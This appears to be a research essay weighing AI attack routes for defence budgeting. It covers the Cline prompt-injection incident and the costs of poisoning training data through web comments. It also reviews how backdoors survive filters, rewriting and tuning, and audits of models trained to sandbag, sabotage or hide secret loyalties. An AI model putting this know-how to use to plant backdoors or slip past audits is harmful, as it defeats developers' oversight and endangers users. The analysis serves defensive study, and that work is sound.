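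Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used an AI agent to sort the bug reports that anyone could submit to its public code repository. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report could lead to the theft of the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Somebody then obtained those credentials and, in February 2026, published an altered version of the tool, which developers downloaded about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. The altered version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on their computers without their permission. Cline found nothing malicious in OpenClaw itself, but the intruder could have installed something worse.

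This case has a count of affected downloads but no estimate of financial loss. As with theft and sabotage, some victims may not have noticed or reported their losses. It is plausible that losses already occur, but supporters can't yet show that this route causes larger losses than the others.

### When the damage spreads beyond one session

Attacks in use are far more common than attacks on training data. People who would defend training data first argue that an attack in use harms one session or one customer at a time, whereas a corrupted model can harm everyone who uses it. This difference would settle the matter if both kinds of attack were equally frequent.

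Suppose a model handles a million prompts a day, 1 per cent contain an injection, and 0.5 per cent of those succeed (all numbers here are invented). That gives 50 successful attacks a day. If each causes a $1,000 loss, the annual total is about $18 million. A 2 per cent annual chance of a poisoning attack that causes a $500 million loss has an expected cost of $10 million a year, so prompt injection is the bigger problem. But if the average injection loss is only $100, the annual total falls to $1.8 million and poisoning is the bigger problem. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the average loss from a successful injection, for which nobody has published a reliable estimate.

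That average probably depends most on what the agent has permission to do. A chatbot that can only answer questions may mislead one person, but an agent with access to a company's email, files and payment system can do far more damage in a single session. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* points out that such an agent may retrieve passwords, run code or move money before a human reviewer can intervene. The UK AI Security Institute found that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets.

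Some agents save notes or settings and read them again in later sessions, so a successful attacker can plant instructions that keep working after the original web page or email is gone. One of the four July demonstrations used poisoned memory, and SmarterArticles reports that real attackers have begun planting malicious configuration files that agents reload and trust. If the agents of 500 employees (an invented number) shared a memory, one planted note could affect all of them until someone deleted it.

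An attack on such an agent can harm more than one session, but it often still harms only one customer, because companies usually keep their data and agents' memories separate. Software suppliers are an important exception. In the Cline case, a weakness in one company's agent led to an altered program on other people's computers.

Corpus poisoning may also harm fewer people than the reply assumes. A backdoor triggered by a company's name, like the one Hu and colleagues tested, would mainly affect that company, whereas a universal jailbreak can work for anyone who learns it, until the developer blocks it.

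The routes differ more clearly in how hard the damage is to repair. A developer can add a filter for a known attack and protect every user of its hosted model at once, though the filter raises the cost of running each query. A company can delete a poisoned note from an agent's memory. Neither measure recovers stolen files or money, but both are much easier than retraining a poisoned model.

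## How likely planted text is to reach a model and change it

Corpus poisoning looked cheap in the earlier examples partly because they left out most of the failures, which the attacker also has to pay for. Whether training data should come first in the budget depends on how much these failures add to the cost.

### From a comment box to a training set

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for an attacker who owns no websites and posts comments on other people's. They split the route into three steps and multiplied the chances of getting through each:

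*P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)*

The researchers first scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They then took saved copies of such pages, replaced the real comments with short questions and answers (37.5 words on average), and converted the pages to plain text with the tool the Olmo team used. The conversion, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Finally, they applied the Olmo team's published filters.

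| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language test | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through about 5.5 per cent of the pages that reach them.

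The wording of the comments made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones. Survival did not improve significantly when GPT-4.1 rewrote the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters. The filters grade whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. An attacker who knew in advance which pages would pass, as an insider might, would need about 350 comments to get 250 through, at a survival rate of 71.9 per cent.

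Buying advertisements turned out to be useless for poisoning training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the slots fill only when a browser runs the page's code. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, none of the text they could extract from the slots came from an advertiser.

### What it costs to get 250 comments in

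The attacker can see which pages have comment sections. If he posts only on those, he needs about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the training set (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). If he picked pages at random, he would have to try about 190,000 of them (250 / 0.0013).

The cost then depends mainly on spam filters, which the estimate leaves out. The table uses an invented price of 5 cents per attempt and varies the share of attempts that the filters block.

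| Comments blocked as spam | Attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,300 | $320 |
| 90% | 63,000 | $3,200 |
| 99% | 630,000 | $32,000 |
| 99.99% | 63 million | $3.2 million |

On RAND's scale, a hobbyist could afford the attack in the first row and a criminal syndicate the one in the third, but the last would take a state's resources. The 99.99 per cent figure is the accuracy advertised by Akismet, a spam filter for websites. Because this is a vendor's claim, and accuracy is not quite the same as the share of spam stopped, it serves only as the pessimistic end of the range. A question and answer with no sales link may also look less like spam than most spam does.

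At the pessimistic end, the attacker would start to run out of places to post. Graf and colleagues separately counted 372,883 pages with comment systems and found that only 84,429 (23 per cent) let people post without an account. The Olmo team's snapshots averaged 2.4 billion pages, so a typical one would contain roughly 19 million pages that allow this, and the attacker would have to try each of them three times.

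The true cost could be higher than these figures. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers tested the posting step only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform. On a live site, a moderator may delete the comment before a crawler next visits. Removing duplicates could also eliminate more poisoned pages than it did in the test. It made no difference in a sample from one snapshot, but it cut the number of pages by three-quarters when the Olmo team compared 104 snapshots. A page that has gained one comment closely resembles its older copies, so the developer may keep a copy from before the comment appeared. If only one poisoned page in four survived this step, the attacker would need about 25,000 comments instead of 6,300.

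A comment is also much shorter than the documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. A 37.5-word comment has about 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, matching their 420,000 tokens would take 8,400 included comments, or about 212,000 posted ones. Assuming 90 per cent are blocked, the larger number of comments would raise the cost from $3,200 to $106,000. Nobody has tested whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents.

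### Planted text that reached real datasets

Some opponents of AI already feed bad text to crawlers. Poison Fountain is a service that sends crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. Other tools, called tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the output of such tools in Common Crawl. They checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed and found 564 distinct documents, only 14 of them from Poison Fountain. All the documents came from three of the addresses. The other five had contributed nothing, for reasons that included limits on how many requests a visitor could make.

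*Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that two crawls that fed into FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, contained 36 pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes. One of those pages, or about 3 per cent, entered FineWeb, as a reconstruction of the dataset's filters had predicted. This is the closest anyone has come to a live test of an estimate of how much planted text gets into a dataset. The test was small and the page was harmless nonsense, but the result suggests that simulated filtering is roughly accurate when the simulation matches the real pipeline.

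The choice of pipeline makes an enormous difference. The same study ran text from Poison Fountain through the filters of three public datasets.

| Dataset whose filters were used | Poison Fountain text that survived | Ordinary crawled pages that survived | Poisoned documents needed to get 250 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% | 490 |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% | 1,900 |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% | 250,000 |

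The poisoned text did better than ordinary pages under two of the three filters, partly because it was all in English and most of the web isn't. Poisoned code did better still. A public filter for code passed 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's output, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code, although about two-thirds of a hand-checked sample contained errors. The code would first have to get into public repositories, a step the study did not test.

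Graf and colleagues used only one pipeline, so their 0.13 per cent could be far too high or too low for a particular company. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that started from 245 billion web pages, wrote its own text extractor, and filtered different subjects by different rules. The developer found that the usual rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of its text on science, code and mathematics. A poisoned comment on a programming forum might therefore get through this developer's filters but not Olmo's. The leading companies don't publish enough about their pipelines for an outsider to estimate the figure for them.

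### How much of the effect survives tuning

To test whether included comments matter, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with a little poison mixed in. The poison praised one company or product over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's. They then took 20 new questions about each pair and compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the promoted name with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A neutral model would favour the promoted name about half the time.

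They then instruction-tuned the models on clean data. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. The table shows how many percentage points the poison moved the preference when it made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
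| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before tuning, the poison had clearly changed every model. After tuning, most of the effect was gone in the largest model, and with 20 questions per pair, its remaining shift of 2.6 points could easily be chance. The poison in these tests was laid out like a chatbot transcript, which is easy to filter. When the researchers removed the labels so that it read like ordinary text, the largest model's shift after tuning was −0.3 points.

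If the decline with model size continued, a frontier model would keep almost none of a preference planted this way. But the largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, and the decline isn't smooth even up to that size.

### Why 250 documents can still be enough

Despite an apparent contradiction, this agrees fairly well at the end of pretraining with the finding by Souly and colleagues that a fixed number of documents can poison a model of any size. Their main experiments stopped at that stage. Graf's team gave each model 40 tokens of text per parameter, so the same percentage meant more poison for a larger model. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01 per cent saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model, at a rate ten times lower, saw about 280,000 and shifted 11.1 points. The match was less close at 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned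 tokens, where the 150-million-parameter model shifted 16.0 points and the largest model 11.2.

The results differ in post-training, and the most likely reason is that only one of the attacks used a trigger. Clean data contains many sentences about cars, aircraft and vaccines, which can all shift a planted preference back towards normal. But it almost never contains a rare trigger phrase, so it does little to correct how the model responds to one.

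A commenter made this argument about the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which uses fine-tuning to make a model favour a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. In *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. They conclude that this attack depends on the share of poisoned examples, not the number. The result fits the argument, but it could also mean that the attack had already reached its full effect at 2,000 examples. A test that changed the share while holding the number fixed would distinguish between these explanations.

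The type of behaviour may also explain why Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. Their backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's program, was more effective in larger models and after clean tuning. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the company-name trigger, the success rate rose from 30.2 per cent after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after instruction tuning, because tuning taught the model the format in which agents issue commands. Bowen and colleagues also found larger models more susceptible, but they put the poison in the fine-tuning data, so no clean tuning followed.

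Agent backdoors seem to need far more poisoned documents than gibberish backdoors do. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues got a success rate of zero in every test. They tested the company-name trigger at all three model sizes and the rare trigger at two. With 2,500 documents, the company-name trigger still did nothing in the two smaller models. The next table converts their document counts into numbers of comments, using the same invented price of 5 cents per attempt and assuming that 90 per cent of attempts are blocked.

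| Poisoned documents in the training set | What they achieved | Comments that must get posted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish after a trigger; no agent backdoor | 6,300 | $3,200 |
| 2,500 | Agent backdoor on at most 1.4% of prompts | 63,000 | $32,000 |
| 500,000 | Agent backdoor on 10.5% (rare trigger) or 92.7% (company name) of prompts in the largest model | 12.6 million | $6.3 million |

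The table makes the attack look easier than it is because it counts each comment as one document, when even the agent poison averaged about 200 tokens. Once failures are counted, a single professional hacker could still afford crude sabotage, but a reliable agent backdoor planted through comments would require a state operation's budget. An attacker might do better using his own pages or public code.

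The low-dose figures are also uncertain, because each comes from one training run. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8 per cent and the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more text, reached only 0.8 per cent, the reverse of the trend at full dose. Chance has a large effect in these experiments. At full dose, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the company-name trigger gave results ranging from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

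The number of poisoned documents an attack needs depends partly on which documents the attacker chooses. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on different sets of poisoned examples, keeping the number of examples and everything else the same. The attack's success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent. Experiments that pick examples at random, as most do, may therefore overstate how many a careful attacker needs. The result comes from fine-tuning, where a researcher can run hundreds of trials, and nobody has repeated it in pretraining.

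### Later training can also revive a backdoor

Graf's models did not go through the later stages of post-training, in which developers usually train on pairs of better and worse answers and then use reinforcement learning. The evidence on how these stages affect a backdoor is mixed, and most of it comes from experiments in which the poison was added during post-training.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples in instruction tuning produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. However, clean training on answer pairs deactivated a backdoor planted at that stage.

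*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean tuning on 5,000 solved programming tasks cut the success rate of a planted agent backdoor from 100 per cent to 40 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49 per cent in a smaller one. Clean reinforcement learning afterwards did not remove the rest, and the rates ended at 44 and 55 per cent. When the trigger always came in the first position, the larger model's rate rose from 51 to 70 per cent during reinforcement learning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that had almost no visible effect before reinforcement learning and grew stronger during it.

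A developer who tests a model halfway through post-training and finds nothing therefore can't assume that the finished model is clean. Similarly, further training might have erased the small shifts that Graf's team measured after instruction tuning.

### Rewriting removes some poison and keeps the rest

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite messy web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects poisoned text. They planted four kinds of poison, each in 257 to 310 pages that had passed the filters, and had a small OpenAI model paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

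| Kind of poison | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Instructions repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| False or slanted claims | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70 per cent of cases, but without the trigger they no longer form a backdoor. If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker would need about 530,000 comments to get 250 examples of gibberish through, but only about 9,700 for 250 slanted claims. Developers who keep the original pages alongside the rewritten ones lose much of this protection.

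Rewriting destroys the crude triggers that can work with a few hundred documents, and tuning weakens the general preferences that rewriting leaves intact. The agent backdoor with the company-name trigger is more worrying because it might survive both. It has already survived tuning, and its poison was ordinary prose with an ordinary-looking file path, so it might survive rewriting too. Nobody has published a test of whether it survives the two together.

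### Do complex goals need more poison than simple triggers?

All the behaviours so far are simple: a string of nonsense, a preference or a fixed command. Planting a secret loyalty would be more ambitious, and researchers disagree about whether it would take much more data.

Some argue that loyalty is harder to plant than a trigger, because a trigger links one cue to one response, whereas a loyal model has to recognise opportunities, judge the risk of discovery, and work out what would help its patron in each new situation. Poisoned examples would have to teach a disposition that carries over to situations the attacker never described. This is why Banerjee and Aarne have doubts about using pretraining data.

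The opposing argument is that an attacker has little to teach the model, because its ordinary training data already describes governments, their aims, and many spies, lobbyists and disloyal employees. The attacker needs only to connect a cue to a pattern of behaviour that the model can already produce. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details that never named Adolf Hitler, and it took on his persona whenever a certain format appeared. Sceptics reply that imitating a famous person on cue is very different from secretly pursuing someone's interests over months.

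Existing experiments don't settle whether harder behaviours need more poison. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular patron, with poison making up 3.125 to 12.5 per cent of the post-training data. The lower figure would be 647 billion tokens in a pretraining corpus the size of JoyAI-LLM Flash's, which no outsider could supply. But the experiment tested whether audits could detect the loyalty, so it doesn't show that a smaller dose would fail. The gap between 250 documents for gibberish and many thousands for an agent backdoor is better evidence that harder behaviours need more poison, though the comparison is uneven because only the agent backdoor had to survive post-training.

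Draganov and colleagues say that nobody can yet predict the minimum amount of poison needed for a given goal. A reader of their post objects that "sophistication" conflates the effect of the poison with the model's own abilities, since both affect how cunningly it behaves. If that is right, the amount of text needed to instil a loyalty could fall as models improve, and an estimate based on today's small models would overstate how much an attacker needs.

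An attacker might also split the attack between pretraining and post-training. Public text could describe in detail a fictional agent, whom he serves and how he hides it. A few innocuous-looking post-training examples could then prompt the model to act like him. Each part would look less suspicious alone, and the attacker would need less access to the private data. Researchers could test this by planting the same loyalty in models trained with and without the background text and comparing how many post-training examples each needs.

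## How likely each attacker is to be caught

The attacker's sum has a single figure, *q*, for the chance of being caught, but an attacker pays the penalty only if three things happen. Somebody has to notice the attack, find its cause and identify the culprit. If *n*, *c* and *a* are the chances of these events, each assuming that the one before it has happened, then

*q = n × c × a*

In the invented example near the start, the briber ran a 30 per cent risk of a penalty, which could come from 50 per cent × 80 per cent × 75 per cent. The corpus poisoner ran a 5 per cent risk, which could come from 50 per cent × 50 per cent × 20 per cent.

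Noticing a backdoor before release makes it useless to the attacker. Finding the cause lets the developer repair the model and block the method. The culprit risks punishment only if someone identifies them.

### What each attack leaves behind

| Route | What may reveal it | What may show the cause | What may identify the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning | Odd behaviour after release | The planted text, which is public | A web host or user account, often anonymous |
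| Insider | Odd behaviour, or an unexplained change | Logs of who changed what | The account that made the change |
| Weight theft | A very large transfer, or a copy that turns up elsewhere | Network and access logs | The account that read the weights |
| Attack in use | A user's complaint or a filter's alert | The transcript | The jailbreaker's account, or the owner of the page |

An attacker who poisons training data leaves the evidence in public, but a developer has to know what to search for among billions of pages. The suspected poisoning of DeepSeek's model was unusually easy to explain because the apparent trigger was the poisoner's own pseudonym.

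Access logs make insiders the easiest culprits to identify. But the logs will point to the wrong person if the attacker used a stolen password, and an executive may be able to withhold them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that auditors who rerun a training job may also struggle to tell tampering from ordinary variation, because training runs are not exactly repeatable.

A developer has its best chance of catching weight theft while the weights are being transferred, because its own model shows no sign of the theft afterwards. A criminal who publishes the weights reveals the theft, but an intelligence service that runs its copy secretly may never reveal it.

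Attacks in use are the easiest to explain, because the transcript usually contains the attacker's words. But someone still has to find the right transcript among millions. An attacker who works through a planted web page also doesn't need an account.

### Filters that know what to look for

Ideally, a developer would notice poison before training on it. *Phantom Transfer* tested whether filters can detect poison even when the defender knows how the attack works. The researchers told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They deleted every answer that hinted at the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. In one of the remaining examples, the model answered "59°" when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

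The researchers then gave a language model a full description of the attack, including the target, and asked it to remove the poison. It caught 1.4 to 5.8 per cent of the examples, depending on the target, which is about the rate at which such filters flag clean text. The researchers asked the trained models 50 questions about their favourite things. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 50 per cent of its answers after random removal of examples, 56 per cent after the informed filter, and 44 per cent after another model had rewritten every answer in the training data. None of the 11 defences tested reliably stopped the attack. The best, a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, stopped one of four attacks on a smaller model.

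These datasets were all poison except in tests of smaller shares, so the attack suits a data vendor or an insider better than a stranger with a website. That makes the attacker easier to identify. If the developer records who supplied each example, it can trace and discard a suspect delivery without understanding how the poison works. The researchers didn't test whether human reviewers would spot a pattern that the filters missed.

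Inductive backdoors are hard to filter out because the training data may not contain any text that a filter would search for. Betley and colleagues showed that a model can infer both the trigger and the harmful behaviour from training data that contains neither. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to act like the benevolent Terminator of the later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

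Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. The results in *Phantom Transfer* are a little more encouraging, because its informed filter removed every poisoned example from two other datasets by Betley and colleagues, including the one that gave a model Hitler's persona. But the filter relied on knowledge of the attack, which a developer screening new data usually won't have.

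Cruder poison is easier to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the poisoned conversations encouraged extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. A small language model rated 100 random conversations from each training set. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it rated most worrying were poisoned. At 3.125 per cent, one of the top three was. These samples are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

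A filter can also expose an attack that it fails to stop. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poison would force an attacker to plant 1,000 times as much. To get 250 documents through, the attacker would have to plant 250,000, and the filter would reject 249,750 of them. A developer who searched the rejected pages for repeated phrases would have a good chance of noticing a campaign that large, though Banerjee and Aarne give the calculation as a reason to doubt filters, since the attack remains affordable.

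### Blind audits of tampered models

If poison gets past the filters, the developer has to find its effect in the finished model. Researchers test this with blind audits, in which one group tampers with some models and another looks for the tampering without being told what it is. Anthropic ran the first such audit in 2025, and three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also describes a much larger test in which an AI agent audited 56 models.

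Two other audits included both tampered and harmless models to check for false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used models trained to underperform on ability tests. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tried Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company's work.

| Audit | Tampered models | Trained to hide it? | Result |
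|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Yes | 3 of 4 teams succeeded |
| Taylor and colleagues | 2, with 3 harmless ones | Yes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, then 2 of 5 when auditors could train them |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3, with 2 harmless ones | No | 5 of 5 for a person helped by an AI agent; the agent alone exposed 1 of the 3 saboteurs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | Yes | 35.5% of attempts succeeded by chatting alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

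Auditors do well against models that don't try to hide and much worse against those that do. In the Anthropic test, the AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, some with clear evidence of sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it averaged its scores and wrote its summary. The human auditor found the evidence in only two hours by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors 160 person-hours for the first attempt and 80 for the second. On the first attempt, the auditors missed one of the two tampered models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, which had distracting quirks such as a tendency to use double negatives. A developer acting on those results would have released a tampered model and delayed three harmless ones.

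*AuditBench* scored its auditing agent generously. The agent could submit ten guesses for each model, and the test couldn't measure false alarms because every model had been tampered with. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the hidden behaviour 51.3 per cent of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent in the hardest.

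Audits of real products may be weaker still. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It broadly agreed with the assessment but doubted that the audit was sensitive enough. The model may have recognised that it was being tested, and METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the audit missed.

A backdoor is harder to detect than a constant bias. *Phantom Transfer* tested a model poisoned to favour Ronald Reagan by asking it direct questions about its preferences. A judge concluded that something was wrong in 100 per cent of evaluations, compared with 30 per cent for a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on a model that showed its bias only when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

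### Banerjee's five reasons for optimism

In May 2026 Dave Banerjee argued that defenders have several advantages against secret loyalties compared with accidental misalignment, in which a model acquires unintended harmful goals during training.

**Defenders can try the attack themselves.** If they know how an attacker would instil a loyalty, they can instil one in a test model and look for traces of the method. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since the method may not leave any. He adds that attackers will want to check that the loyalty has taken hold, so it must be detectable somehow.

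Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) provides the best support. It found that backdoored models, when prompted with only the markers that structure a chat, often reproduced fragments of their poisoned training data, including the trigger. These fragments help to identify the cause of the backdoor as well as detect it. Matsuoka reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed responses to a trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent.

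The scanner works less well when the trigger is a meaning instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to it. Traces can also depend on the training method. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models when the researchers changed the learning rate, although a correction fixed this. Rehearsal therefore works best when the defender guesses the attacker's training method. The attacker's own check gives the defender little help, because the attacker can use a trigger that nobody else knows.

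Banerjee expects attackers to have AI research agents do the difficult work of instilling a loyalty in a model. The attacker would have to instruct those agents in plain language, so a developer could look for the request in its chat logs. This would catch a careless insider but miss someone who trained the tampered model elsewhere or planted text on the web, and an executive might control the logs. An insider could also pass the request off as safety research. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteur models for a legitimate reason, and their instructions would have looked much like a real attacker's.

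**One attacker is unlikely to compromise every developer.** A customer could therefore have models from several companies check one another's work. Banerjee concedes that this fails if one company pulls far ahead of the rest. Cross-checking is a better defence against insiders than against poisoned data, because developers share public sources and sometimes vendors. In *Phantom Transfer*, data generated by one Google model gave models from other companies the same bias. After training on the pro-Reagan data, Llama 3.1 8B named Reagan in 74 per cent of its answers and Qwen3 14B in 96 per cent. If the developers of both models had bought that data, neither model would have been a reliable check on the other.

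**Catching an attacker once can stop him for good.** A developer can dismiss an engineer who plants a loyalty, and other companies can refuse to hire him. Banerjee accepts that this works less well against states, which can recruit someone else. It also depends on identifying the attacker, which is often the hardest of the three steps. Knowing whom a model favours doesn't prove who tampered with it, since an attacker could frame a rival. A model's bias may also have no attacker behind it, as in xAI's account of why Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's opinions.

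**Few people are plausible beneficiaries.** Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority people whom a model might secretly serve, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each one.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* directly tests this idea. When the auditors didn't know which politician the model favoured, none of the models' answers to a fixed set of prompts revealed the loyalty, even if the auditors knew the circumstances that activated it. When they knew the politician but not the circumstances, up to 17 per cent of answers revealed it. Even a low rate can expose a model, because an auditor can ask many times and needs only one revealing answer. But none of the 150 answers from the model with the smallest share of poisoned training data revealed the loyalty.

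Auditors would therefore have to search for the right circumstances as well as the right person. With 25 people, 40 possible circumstances (an invented number) and 20 test conversations for each combination, they would need 20,000 conversations. With 2,000 people they would need 1.6 million.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that might shorten the search. Suspect models were briefly trained on open examples of the behaviour being looked for, with only a small fraction of the adjustable weights changed. Models that already had the behaviour picked it up faster. This separated five tampered models from clean ones without the trigger, after ten prompting methods had failed. An auditor might therefore need one test per person instead of one per combination of person and trigger. But the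 paper didn't test loyalty to a particular person or compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Do the reasons hold for theft and prompt injection?

A developer choosing between defences needs a different comparison from Banerjee's, because theft and prompt injection also have human culprits.

| Reason | Weight theft | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can rehearse the attack | Holds: they can stage a break-in and test their alarms | Holds, but attackers adapt to the defence |
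| The attacker uses plain language | Holds only if he uses the developer's own AI to break in | Holds, but his words are mixed in with everything else the model reads |
| Developers' failures are independent | No help: a copied model behaves normally | Holds in part: a second model may ignore the instructions |
| Catching him once stops him | Fails: he may still have the weights | Fails: other people can reuse the method |
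| There are few suspects | Holds in part: few groups can rob a well-defended developer | Fails: anyone can publish a page |

The fourth and fifth reasons do favour defenders against secret loyalties, provided they can attribute the attack. But theft and prompt injection each produce something defenders can detect at the time, either a large transfer or a suspicious transcript, while a secretly loyal model may do nothing unusual for months. Banerjee's argument is a good reason to think secret loyalties are easier to find than accidental misalignment, but it doesn't justify spending less on defending against them than against the other attacks.

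### When punishment deters

Banerjee sees deterrence as the aim. Defenders can deter an attack by making the expected penalty greater than the gain, even if the attack remains possible. Better detection achieves this only if defenders are then likely to identify the attacker.

In the invented example, the corpus poisoner's expected penalty was $5,000. If the developer raised its chance of noticing from 50 to 100 per cent, the expected penalty would rise to $10,000, which is still small compared with an expected gain of $200,000. For the briber, the same improvement would raise the expected penalty from $1.5 million to $3 million and cut his expected profit from $2 million to $500,000.

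Detecting corpus poisoning is more useful for preventing attacks than for punishing attackers. If the developer found half of the working backdoors before release, the poisoner's expected gain would fall by $100,000, twenty times the effect of the extra penalty.

Identifying a culprit doesn't guarantee punishment. Banerjee and Aarne note that American espionage law clearly covers tampering on behalf of a foreign government, but they know of no case that tests whether computer-crime law covers tampering by an employee with legitimate access. Links to a foreign government can also be hard to prove, as Linwei Ding's partial acquittal showed.

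States are even harder to punish. The victim's government has to accuse them, which may mean revealing its sources, and then impose a penalty they care about. Suppose this happens in one case in ten (an invented rate). A state behind the bribery scheme would then face a 3 per cent risk of punishment instead of 30 per cent. The penalty would have to exceed $117 million to make the bribe unprofitable, compared with about $12 million for a criminal who is always punished once identified. A state that is exposed can still lose a recruit, a stolen account or a software exploit, and the developer can impose those losses without diplomatic help.

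### What the lack of known cases shows

Nobody has confirmed a damaging backdoor in a frontier model, but how reassuring that is depends on how often such attacks are discovered. If each successful poisoning had a 10 per cent chance of discovery (an invented rate), the chance that ten of them would all stay hidden would be 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

If each attack has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, someone who initially thought zero and ten successful attacks equally likely should lower the probability of ten from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent after hearing of no cases. The chance of hearing of no cases would fall below 5 per cent only after 29 attacks, or after five if each had a 50 per cent chance of discovery.

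The calculation treats each discovery as independent, which may be too optimistic. If all ten attackers used the same method, and there were a 10 per cent chance that anyone had learned to detect it, all ten would stay hidden 90 per cent of the time. There has also been less time to discover recent attacks.

The four kinds of attack differ greatly in how often they are discovered. Prompt injections often leave a transcript and a victim who complains, so a company that looks for them and finds few probably has few. A quiet theft or a dormant backdoor produces no complaint, so it can go unnoticed. A developer that sets its budget by counting known incidents will therefore spend too much on the attacks that are easiest to notice.

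## What a successful attack is worth, and to whom

Known incidents are a poor guide to future attacks, so a developer also has to ask who would gain from one. The same backdoor can be very valuable to one attacker and worthless to another. Its value falls if the attacker has to wait to use it or can't be sure when it will work, or if other people can use it too.

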